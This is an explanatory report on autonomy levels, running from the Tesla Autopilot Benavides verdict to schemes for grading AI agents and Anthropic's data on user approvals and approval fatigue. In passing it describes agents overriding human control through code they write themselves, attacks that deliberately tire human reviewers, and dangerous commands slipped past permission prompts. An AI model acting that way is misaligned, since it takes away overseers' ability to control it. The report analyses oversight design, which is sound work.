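In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom noted that both sides agreed Autopilot was a Level 2 system. McGee, the driver, testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that noticing a stop sign was his job. The parties also agreed that he could have avoided the collision, or made it less severe, by doing that job. Under J3016, this would leave little to discuss, because McGee had neglected the driver's role.

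Tesla asked Bloom to end the case before trial on roughly that basis. She refused, because under Florida law an injury can have more than one legal cause, and a cause need not be the main one. McGee's admitted failure didn't rule out a failure in the design as another cause.

The alleged design defects concerned how Tesla had set up the driver's role. According to the owner's manual, Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was only for highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver, but the software let McGee engage Autopilot on a two-lane county road. J3016 does not resolve such a conflict between manual and software, but under product liability law a jury can treat the conflict itself as a defect.

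The second complaint was about monitoring. In three months of ownership, McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. After a strikeout he would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and continue using Autopilot. Tesla's design relied on an attentive driver, but the company did not significantly restrict his access to Autopilot even though it had recorded this misuse.

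(Bloom did not find that these defects existed or caused the crash. At that stage she had to draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiffs' favour, and she decided only that a jury could reach those conclusions.)

### What drivers believed, and why it mattered

McGee's beliefs were relevant to a separate claim, that Tesla had failed to warn him adequately. Under Florida law, a manufacturer has no duty to warn of a danger that is obvious or that the user already knows about. Tesla argued that every licensed driver knows it is dangerous not to watch the road. Bloom thought the question was instead whether people know the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision.

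Two beliefs were therefore relevant. One was what a reasonable consumer would believe, which didn't depend on whether McGee had heard Tesla's claims. Bloom could consider statements by Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers, although there was no evidence that McGee knew of them.

The other was McGee's own belief about Autopilot, which he described as a "copilot" that he understood would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes. Bloom compared him to a captain who accepts responsibility for the voyage but thinks the first mate can handle the ship. The Level 2 label covers the driver's duty to watch the road, but it gives no information about what happens if he stops for a few seconds. A driver can know that duty perfectly well and still be badly wrong about what happens when he looks away.

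Surveys suggest that names affect these expectations. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, surveyed about 2,000 drivers on the names of five driver assistance systems, without identifying the car brands. Although all five systems were Level 2, 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with at most 33% for each of the other names.

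Experience with a system doesn't reliably correct the impression. In a survey of about 600 regular users of three such systems, published by the Institute in 2022, 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise, 42% of those with Autopilot and 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were comfortable treating their vehicle as fully self-driving. Super Cruise's name suggests relatively little automation, but the system is designed for hands-free use on some roads, which may influence drivers' impressions more than the name does. The survey can't separate the effect of a name from that of the design or the kind of person who buys each car.

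Tesla had commissioned its own survey in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. Bloom's order describes this as a significant number. The result favours Tesla in that it suggests the typical customer doesn't believe this, but 7% is a large share of drivers on public roads to be wrong about who is driving. The much higher American figures come from different questions. Someone may think it safe to let go of the wheel, or feel comfortable doing so, without believing that the car drives itself.

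Bloom's order also cites NHTSA's conclusion that the term "Autopilot" is misleading because it "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control". But the plaintiffs' expert, Mary Cummings, conceded that she had no empirical data showing that the term confused users. The Institute's surveys would only partly fill that gap, because they show what people infer from a name or report about their habits, whereas McGee also had three months of warning chimes to learn from.

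### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, and set compensatory damages at $129 million. Tesla's share came to about $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). McGee will not pay his share because he was not a defendant (Reuters, 2025). The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought the company's total to $243 million.

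Jurors don't publish their reasons, but this division of blame fits the evidence. Under the Level 2 label, the driver was responsible for watching the road, and the driver received most of the blame. The label left open whether Tesla should have allowed Autopilot on that road or kept providing it to a driver with that history.

Other juries had sided with Tesla. Clyde & Co's *Latest Verdict Against Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Will Embolden Plaintiffs with Similar Claims* (2025) describes two such cases. In one, a driver named Hsu sued after her car swerved into a central barrier. In the other, Micah Lee died when his car left the road and hit a tree. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Benavides was the first of these trials in which the victim was a third party. This probably made it harder to put all the blame on the driver,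 since the people he hit hadn't agreed to anything or read a manual. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Lee's crash also injured two passengers and Tesla still won.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla, listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

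The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues for reversal on the grounds that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that ordinary consumers did not expect a car to restrict where they used driver assistance or to watch them with a camera. It adds that the verdict penalises Tesla for offering Autopilot at all, since nobody claims that a car without it would have needed these safeguards.

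This last point is less persuasive than it seems, because a car without Autopilot gives its driver no reason to think that something else is watching the road. The extra safeguards address a risk that Autopilot itself creates. The brief's point about 2019 is stronger, because Florida law judges a design by the technology of its time. The plaintiffs answer that limiting where Autopilot worked and monitoring the driver better would have kept McGee more attentive. Even Cummings accepted that McGee's phone might have distracted him without Autopilot.

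The punitive damages look more vulnerable. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages. Bloom calculated from the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. The Chamber calculates from Tesla's share, which would cap them at about $128 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

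The Chamber would prefer to remove the punitive award altogether, and it relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. The court reasoned that the features were state of the art and met industry and regulatory standards, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. The plaintiff therefore couldn't show that Tesla knew, or should have known, that what the court called "SAE Level 2 driving assistance features" would probably kill or badly injure someone. If the Eleventh Circuit follows *Banner*, Tesla could escape the $200 million in punitive damages and still owe the $42.6 million. A manufacturer can describe the driver's role accurately enough to avoid punitive damages and still be liable for designing the car badly for that role.

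## How developers and researchers grade the autonomy of agents

Legislators and courts had to decide what to do with one set of driving levels, but people who build or buy AI agents have to choose among many. Most of these schemes run from 0 or 1 up to 5, and several borrow openly from SAE J3016. They grade different things, though, so "Level 3" means little unless you know which scheme it comes from. Some schemes describe the user's role, while others describe the agent's judgement, the model's control over the program, or the freedom an organisation allows.

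### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues grade an agent by what its user does. They follow one imaginary agent through all five of their levels. It can browse the web, run code and write documents, and its user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The model, the tools and the request never change, but the user's role does:

1. Operator: the user plans the work, and the agent helps when called, for instance by summarising a report. It may suggest an action but doesn't take it until the user agrees.
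2. Collaborator: the user and the agent agree a plan and split the tasks. The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge. The user can pause it and request changes.
4. Approver: the user steps in only when the agent gets stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential. The user can list in advance which actions need approval.
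5. Observer: the user can read a log of the agent's activity and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

An agent moves up a level when its developer reduces the user's involvement. At Level 3, you may be unable to edit the agent's work or take over directly, and may have to message it and hope that it makes the right change. The step from Level 2 to Level 3 is easy to overlook because an agent that keeps asking for your opinion seems easy to control.

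Others already use the scheme. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* adapts them and adds a separate five-level scale for the agent's operational reach. It treats reversibility as part of reach, because whether anyone can undo an action depends on the tool and the cost of rolling back. Human approval doesn't make an action easier to undo; a letter is just as hard to unsend if an employee approved it first.

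### How far autonomy is a design decision

Feng and colleagues' main claim is that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. Even a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They use the contrast between the calculator agent and the many-tool agent to argue that giving an agent more tools doesn't require supervising it less.

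The claim is most convincing where ordinary software can enforce the choice. A developer can make any agent stop before every action, or before every action on a list, without relying on the model's judgement. At Level 3, however, the agent has to work out when the user's opinion would help and what to ask about. Feng and colleagues list the timing of consultation as an open question and note that a Level 4 agent may struggle to tell which actions are consequential. A developer can instruct a weak agent to consult its user at the right moments, but it will probably miss many of them. Capability therefore limits which levels a developer can deliver, but it doesn't determine which of those the developer should pick.

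### Scales adapted from driving

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the driving levels into a scale from A.0 to A.5. It measures how far an agent can act without direction or control from its "principal", usually the person or people it works for. An A.0 system acts only as the principal dictates. An A.1 system can do one task, and an A.2 system can do a range of tasks, but the principal must stay ready to take control. An A.3 agent does most tasks independently and relies on the principal's input for critical decisions. An A.4 agent does everything alone in certain circumstances and has human oversight outside them, while an A.5 agent has no oversight.

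They grade three other properties separately: the complexity of the agent's goals, the breadth of its abilities and its "efficacy", which combines how much the agent can change with the kind of environment it acts in. In their examples, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both get A.3 for autonomy. But AlphaGo gets only E.1 for efficacy, because it can affect only a game, while Claude gets E.3. A Waymo self-driving car gets A.4 and E.4. Someone who read only the autonomy grades might think a Go program needs as much oversight as a model that can operate a computer.

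Their categories of environment fit software agents less well. An environment is simulated, physical or "mediated", meaning the agent affects the real world only through human intermediaries. An agent that changes a customer's record in a live database fits none of these categories, since the record is real, no person carries out the change and nothing tangible moves. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe Claude's environment as primarily mediated, and add that it can act more directly by calling other software, but many agents do most of their work through such calls.

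Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, also starts from the vehicle levels but focuses on the agent's ability to make decisions without a human teammate. A factory arm that repeats fixed motions even when a part is missing is at Level 0, and a grammar checker that only suggests corrections is at Level 1. A robot vacuum is at Level 2 because it cleans alone but needs help with new obstacles. At Level 3 the agent must decide for itself when to hand back control. Mirsky's example is a surgical robot that stitches a wound and calls the surgeon if it bleeds unexpectedly. A Level 4 warehouse robot works unsupervised inside a fenced area, though people can override it. A Level 5 system could run a farm's planting, irrigation and harvest with no oversight.

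To reach Mirsky's Level 3, an agent must watch its own limits and start the handover to its owner, not just get stuck and wait. A developer therefore can't raise an agent to Level 3 simply by removing supervision. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studies agents that send email, manage files and run commands on a computer, but places them at Level 2 because they don't reliably recognise when a task exceeds their competence or when to defer to their owner. If an owner left such an agent to work alone and only checked its logs, it would still be at Level 2 on Mirsky's scale, but at or near Level 5 on the scale used by Feng and colleagues.

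Some scales for particular fields measure different things at different levels. *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) grades agents that manage, clean and analyse data on a scale modelled on J3016. A Level 1 agent answers queries. At Level 2 it carries out procedures inside a process that a person designed, and at Level 3 it designs the process under supervision. At Level 4 it works unsupervised and finds its own problems to work on, and at Level 5 it invents new methods. The last step depends on originality, so an agent that applied standard methods would not get past Level 4, even if it worked for years without human involvement.

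The scale in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) has a similar problem. Its six levels are supposed to describe human intervention and don't by themselves measure intelligence or scientific merit. But a Level 5 system can identify important scientific problems and create new concepts, which probably requires a fair amount of both.

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) defines only three levels of autonomy for medical agents. At Level 1, a clinician confirms every decision. At Level 2, the agent breaks a task into parts, uses specialised tools and presents results for the clinician to review before any clinical action. No current system fully reaches Level 3, the highest level.

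### What the model controls, and what it can do

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, grade an agent by how much of the program's flow the model decides, rather than by the user's role. In a "simple processor", the program prints the model's output and nothing else depends on it. In a "router", the model chooses between paths that a developer wrote. At the next level, it chooses which tool to call and with what inputs. A "multi-step agent" also decides whether to continue and what to do next, and a "fully autonomous agent" writes and runs new code.

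An engineer can apply most of this scale by reading the program, without asking what anyone intended. But the scale doesn't record whether a person approves the steps. Feng and colleagues describe an imaginary agent that has a tool for running code at all five of their levels, so it could count as fully autonomous on this scale while its user was still approving everything it ran. This scale's definition of full autonomy is narrower than its table, because the definition requires code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent confined to a sealed test environment seems fully autonomous by the table but not by the definition.

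The argument against full autonomy depends on that last class. Developers control which code an agent can run at every level up to the multi-step agent, so they can, for example, block it from contacting third parties. An agent that writes and runs its own code can create security breaches its developers didn't foresee, and might override human control. Mitchell and colleagues examined fourteen values, including safety, privacy and security, and found many risks that grow with autonomy but no clear benefit from the final step. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and only human cross-checking revealed the error.

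They analysed research, product descriptions and news reports, which can identify plausible risks but can't show how much more often fully autonomous agents cause harm. The missile alarm is a good argument for a human check on rare and catastrophic decisions, but is less relevant to an agent that tidies spreadsheets. Feng and colleagues defend their Level 5 in a few cases, where information may be so complex that a user's intervention makes the result worse, or where a closed environment can keep an agent's mistakes from affecting the outside world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are contained, its abilities limited and its goals robustly aligned. The disagreement is smaller than the paper's title suggests, because a Level 5 agent with a working off-switch is still under human control.

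The earlier *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) ranks AI systems by breadth and by performance against skilled adults. A second scale in the paper grades autonomy by how people work with the AI, from not using it at all (Level 0) to using it as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert or agent (Levels 1 to 5). Greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels but doesn't determine which one people use. For instance, a learner may still need a car with no automation for a driving test, even when cars can drive themselves everywhere.

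The paper expected Level 5 to become workable with "Exceptional AGI", meaning general AI at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults, or with superintelligence. It also assumed that a Level 5 system would know when to consult a human. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* lacked this ability, but their owners had still given them email accounts and a command line. Unlocking may describe when a level works well, but it poorly predicts when people will start using it.

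### Separate scores for capability and permission

Zheng and colleagues object that scales modelled on driving often combine what an agent can do with what it may do. Their framework, published in July 2026, gives each agent two scores. The capability score runs from C1, for a system that returns results when called, through C3, for one that completes tasks people have defined, to C5, for one that could run an entire operation. The permission score has informal names that describe the human's part:

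- A1, "hands on": a person calls the agent for each small task.
- A2, "instructions on": the agent gives advice, and people carry it out.
- A3, "eyes on": the agent acts under supervision.
- A4, "mind on": people set goals and limits in advance but don't approve each step.
- A5, "mind off": people set policies, and the agent makes the decisions.

An agent's autonomy level can't exceed its capability level, so a C4 agent can get at most A4. Reviewers ask whether the risk is acceptable at that level, and lower the level until it is. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the application.

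ExxonMobil has graded two agents this way. One repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. When asked, it locates the gaps, reads the logs to find the cause and starts a repair job. It scored C4, but the company allowed only A3 because an unsupervised repair job can corrupt other data downstream. The other answers questions from oil field engineers, who review about 20,000 reports a year. It scored C3 and got A2, so it may only advise. If it recommended the wrong size of equipment and nobody noticed, the company couldn't undo the mistake once the equipment was down the well.

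The paper presents these cases as a demonstration that the framework manages risk effectively. The cases show that reviewers could apply the framework and that the two scores can differ, but the paper doesn't report any accidents that the framework prevented or compare the results with those of a single scale. The framework still has a practical advantage, because the company can raise or lower an agent's permission without assessing its capability again.

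A3 is less precise than it looks, however, because two A3 agents can differ in whether anyone checks an action before it happens. Under the framework, an A3 action must have human approval, be reversible or come with some other way to limit the damage.

### The same number in different schemes

The table compares the schemes. Mitchell and colleagues name their classes instead of numbering them, so the table numbers them in order from 0, where the model has no effect on the program's flow.

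| Scheme | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | None | User operates | User collaborates | User advises | User approves | User observes |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Acts only as told | One task | Several tasks, principal ready to take over | Most tasks, human input on critical decisions | All tasks in some circumstances | All tasks, no oversight |
| Mirsky | Fixed program | Supports a human | Does defined sub-tasks alone | Decides when to hand back control | Works alone within limits, human can override | Works alone in all conditions |
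| Zhu and colleagues | Human does everything | Answers queries | Follows a human's process | Designs the process, supervised | Finds its own problems, unsupervised | Invents methods |
| Morris and colleagues | No AI | AI as tool | AI as consultant | AI as collaborator | AI as expert | AI as agent |
| Zheng and colleagues, permission | None | Runs when called | Advises | Acts under supervision | Pursues goals, no step-by-step approval | Decides within policies |
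| Zheng and colleagues, capability | None | Returns results | Helps with decisions | Completes defined tasks | Plans from a goal | Runs operations |
| Mitchell and colleagues | No effect on flow | Chooses a path | Chooses a tool | Controls the loop | Writes and runs code | None |
| *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* | None | Clinician confirms | Clinician reviews | Highest level | None | None |

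The scales differ most at Level 3. For medical agents, this level is a goal that nobody has fully reached, while Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to fall between A1 and A3. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user gives regular advice at Level 3, and in Mirsky's, the agent recognizes its limits. At Level 4, Zhu and colleagues remove supervision completely, but Feng and colleagues still require a person to approve consequential actions.

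Like the level numbers, the level names mean different things in different schemes. Morris and colleagues call the AI a "consultant" at Level 2, while Feng and colleagues call the user a "consultant" at Level 3. "Collaborator" is Level 3 in the first scheme and Level 2 in the second. The name of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a computer, adds to the confusion because Feng and colleagues class it at Level 2, where the user is no longer the operator.

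A vendor that wants a reassuring number can probably find a scheme that provides one.

### Classifying the lender's agent

Under the invented lender's manual, an employee must approve every refusal to postpone a loan payment, but the agent can grant requests without anyone's approval.

This is Level 4 for Feng and colleagues, because the user signs off on consequential actions and otherwise leaves the agent alone. It is A.3 for Kasirzadeh and Gabriel if a refusal counts as a critical decision. It is Level 2 in Mirsky's scheme, because a fixed rule sends refusals to the employee and the agent doesn't have to recognise when it needs help. The agent could reach Level 3 if it also noticed unusual cases, such as a letter mentioning that the borrower had died, and passed them to a person without being told to, but the manual doesn't describe any such ability.

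On Zheng and colleagues' permission scale, the agent's refusals fit A3 because a person approves them. Its grants fit A3 only if the lender can reverse them or limit the damage from a wrong one. Otherwise, the agent is closer to A4. Zheng and colleagues also score capability, which requires testing the agent. Placing the agent in one of Mitchell and colleagues' classes requires examining its software. It is a multi-step agent if the model chooses its own next action, but only a router if the vendor's code fixes every step and the model just picks "grant" or "refuse".

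A careful reader could therefore describe the same manual as Level 4, Level 3 or Level 2. The schemes also rate the agent differently under the lender's weekend setting, which lets refusals go out without the employee. The setting moves the agent close to Level 5 for Feng and colleagues, although the employee could presumably still turn it off. The agent stays at Mirsky's Level 2 because the setting doesn't make it better at noticing its own mistakes. A borrower who wants to know whether a person saw the letter should ask for the Feng level. The lender's risk manager should ask for both levels, since a low Mirsky level is a good reason not to turn on the weekend setting.

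### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

J3016 can describe a car's automation in one digit partly because driving is a single task with known parts, the manufacturer can specify the driving conditions, and a car in trouble can usually stop somewhere safe. AI agents have only partial equivalents of these features.

For an AI agent, the closest equivalent of the driving task is the job in the user's request. This comparison works well enough for the lender's agent, whose job has a few known steps, but badly for a request such as "help me understand the economic impact of generative AI", where much of the work is deciding what the job includes. J3016 also deliberately leaves the choice of destination out of the driving task. Two other scales have six levels like J3016 but include a comparable choice in their upper levels. On the scale of Zhu and colleagues, an agent reaches Level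 4 partly by choosing its own problems, and a system ranks higher on the AI scientist scale if it forms its own questions.

An agent's tools, data access and permissions stand in for the operational design domain, the conditions in which a driving feature is meant to work. In one way they are better, because software can block a forbidden tool completely, whereas no one can control the weather. But they limit what the agent can do more than what it may encounter. The lender can restrict its agent to postponement requests, but it can't list everything a borrower might write in one. A car can also measure its own speed, whereas an agent may have no comparable sign that it has left the range of cases it handles well, and the agents in *Agents of Chaos* often didn't notice when they had.

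The safe stop is the hardest part to replace. An agent that asks before acting is easier to stop safely than a car, because it has no momentum and can wait hours for an answer. Stopping an agent partway through a task is riskier. Suppose the lender's agent has moved a payment date in one system but not yet in the system that charges late fees. An off-switch would prevent further actions but leave the borrower with two different dates. Even a pause before the agent does anything can be costly if the payment falls due in the meantime.

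Undoing an action can sometimes replace a safe stop. Zheng and colleagues count changes to a code repository as reversible, since a developer can restore the earlier version, but they do not count commands sent to an industrial chemical process. Once someone has read an email or a stranger has received private data, the action cannot be undone, so the protection has to come beforehand, from requiring approval or withholding access.

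The driving comparison is therefore most useful for narrow agents whose actions are reversible. For a general agent, a driving-style level can still describe who is supposed to do what, but no one should take it as evidence that the agent has a known domain or a safe way to stop.

### The objection to levels as such

Levels of autonomy are much older than AI agents. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles in 1978, and scales based on it later spread through the American military. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommended abandoning levels of autonomy and titled one section "Defining Levels of Autonomy is Not Useful".

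The Board's first reason was that a system rarely has one level. A mission involves many functions, often running at the same time, and each can divide the work between people and computers differently. An unmanned aircraft might follow its route without help while a person decides where to point its camera, and the division might change again for landing. A single level for the aircraft would be wrong for at least one of these functions.

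The Defense Science Board also thought that people had misunderstood what the levels were for. Engineers could use Sheridan's scale to describe how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, but military planners treated the levels as a series of increasingly difficult targets. According to the board, this encouraged developers to build the computer functions that the next level required without asking which combination of people and machines would do the job best. The resulting systems coped poorly with surprises and needed extra staff to make up for their shortcomings.

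The Board proposed that designers write down, for each function, what the computer does and what the person does in each phase of a mission and for each kind of user, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander. Designers would also state the trade-offs, such as how much adaptability they had given up for better performance in expected conditions.

The usual reply is that levels help people communicate. Zhu and colleagues credit J3016 with giving users, manufacturers, regulators and insurers a common language, and hope to do the same for data agents. Without a common language, they argue, users may trust a bad result or reject a good one, and nobody knows who is responsible when an agent goes beyond its abilities. Mitchell and colleagues also want developers and users to adopt levels widely. Zheng and colleagues say that, in ExxonMobil's experience, names such as "hands on" and "mind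 on" have worked well for communication.

Experience with cars only partly supports this reply. Engineers and regulators do use J3016 as a common language, but people often misread its levels as a ranking. AI agents don't even have an agreed standard. *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, a War on the Rocks commentary on military robots, complained that different writers' levels "rarely agree", and the schemes for AI agents have the same problem.

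The reply also doesn't answer the Board's main complaint, which was about designing systems by levels. People who have agreed on a scheme can use a level as shorthand and still design the agent function by function. J3016 grades each driving feature separately, and a developer could likewise give one level to the lender's refusals and another to its grants.

For a manual or a contract, a short list would be better still. For each kind of action, it would state who decides, who can stop it and whether anyone can undo it. The lender's list would need only a few lines, but it would have to include the grants and the weekends, which "Level 4" leaves out.

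## How users and deployers settle autonomy in practice

People who hand work to an agent want to know whether they can stop approving each step, whether they can leave while it works, and whether an event can start it without them. Few look up its autonomy level first. An agent can meet one of these conditions but not another. A coding agent that runs commands without approval may still need someone nearby to answer its questions, and an agent that starts whenever an email arrives may still hold its reply until a person approves it.

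The answers describe the autonomy agents exercise in practice, so they have to come from records of actual use. The best records cover coding agents, and the companies that hold those records usually have a commercial interest in what they show.

### Anthropic's study of its own users

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how much autonomy people give agents that run on Claude. Anthropic followed whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. It also examined 998,481 individual tool calls from its public API, through which customers connect their own software to Claude. These calls came from a much wider range of agents, but Anthropic couldn't join them into sessions. To protect privacy, Claude did most of the classifying.

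At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn runs from the moment Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.)

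Anthropic thinks that as users gain experience, they let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, instead of checking each action beforehand. That is plausible, but the figures could have other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to stay, and some may have been comfortable with automatic approval from the start.

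The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests the fall may be due to rapid growth in users and a return from holiday projects to ordinary work. The earlier rise was smooth across model releases, whereas if capability alone had caused it, turn length would probably have jumped with each new model. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. Turn length is only a rough measure of how much autonomy users give, because a faster model finishes sooner under the same supervision.

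On the public API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper bound. When its staff checked Claude's classifications, the "no human" ones were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, for instance when the "human" text was a message the agent was moderating. To a lesser extent, the figure may also miss human involvement, because customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The 73% is also a share of calls, not of agents, so an agent that edits 500 files counts for far more than one that sends a single email.

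Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving every step gets less practical as the number of steps grows, so this kind of check is hardest to keep up on the tasks where a person might most want a check.

Anthropic sells the product it studied and benefits if customers conclude that they can safely leave the agent alone for longer. It is also one of the few organisations that could have collected this data.

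### Later figures

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked at who makes the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each prompt set off around ten actions. By this measure, a user can direct the work without approving anything. But the analysis covers only interactive sessions, so it largely leaves out unattended runs, and Anthropic says the use it excluded is "a substantial share of activity".

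Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* gives figures from outside Anthropic, though Jellyfish is also a vendor, selling software that measures engineering teams. The median Claude Code session in its data lasted one minute, and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. Jellyfish has different customers, adds a minute to every duration and counts idle time, so its figures don't show that turns doubled in length after Anthropic's study. One of its longest runs lasted over three hours because the agent was waiting for automated tests to finish.

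Jellyfish also reports "low supervision" in 83% of the longest turns. The figure is high partly because of how the terms are defined. A turn ends when the user types something, so a very long turn is bound to contain little typing, and a person who watches the screen without typing counts as absent.

### Why counting approvals misreads oversight

The simplest way to measure human involvement is to count how often a person approves an agent's actions. This count can understate involvement, since a user on automatic approval may be watching closely and ready to interrupt. It can also overstate involvement, since a user who approves every action may not be reading any of them.

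Much of the contact between a person and an agent isn't about approval. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In Anthropic's sample, when Claude Code stopped, it offered the user a choice between approaches 35% of the time and asked for approval 11% of the time. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%), and in 17% of cases they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

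Anthropic therefore treats autonomy as the joint result of model, user and product, and thinks tests before release can't fully describe it.

Anthropic also concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, and should instead ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. The case against mandatory approval has good support, including from researchers who don't sell agents. The proposed alternative has less support, because a rising interruption rate shows that users step in, but not whether they do so at the right moments.

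### Approval fatigue

People develop "approval fatigue" when they see so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. But the August article also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for a whole task. They were evidently willing to refuse when the question seemed worth their time.

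Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks and knew they were in an evaluation but not what it was testing. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Real users may block such commands more often, because the testers weren't working on their own code and had less to lose, but that difference less easily explains the decline within sessions.

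People do much better when they expect trouble. Alex Wauters made a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. In Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, the average player caught about two-thirds of the threats, over more than 40,000 runs. But roughly a third of the commands were threats, and players knew they were looking for them. The commands differed from those in Anthropic's experiment, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that many people can recognise a dangerous command and fail to do so at work because dangerous commands are rare there. (About 7% of players approved everything, even in the game.)

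Even people who pay attention to approval requests may lack the information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and found that automatic approval played a part in 80 and uninformative prompts in 31. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the information a person needs may not be in the action itself. For example, an employee who sees only the lender's refusal letter can't tell that the agent misread the borrower's income three steps earlier.

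*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goal while also judging the agent's accuracy and foreseeing the consequences of each step. Every prompt from the agent then delays the result they want.

More prompts can therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and finds that the second can have the worse outcome. This result comes from a model, not from observing real reviewers, and the best number of prompts depends on how quickly reviewers tire. But it gives reason to doubt that an agent which asks more often is under closer control. Google DeepMind also anticipates attacks that wear reviewers down on purpose, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

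### When the developer changes the default

Many users had already decided for themselves how much autonomy to give an agent. By the summer of 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

On 14 August, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a second model then reviews Claude Code's actions so that the user doesn't have to. If the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers.

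Willison accepts that this is better than constantly asking people to approve things, but notes that it still lets through 11% of the dangerous actions. Whether it is an improvement depends on what the user did before. It adds a review step for someone who had switched off every prompt, but someone who read each request carefully can no longer do so unless they switch back to manual approval, which Anthropic still recommends for high-stakes changes to live systems.

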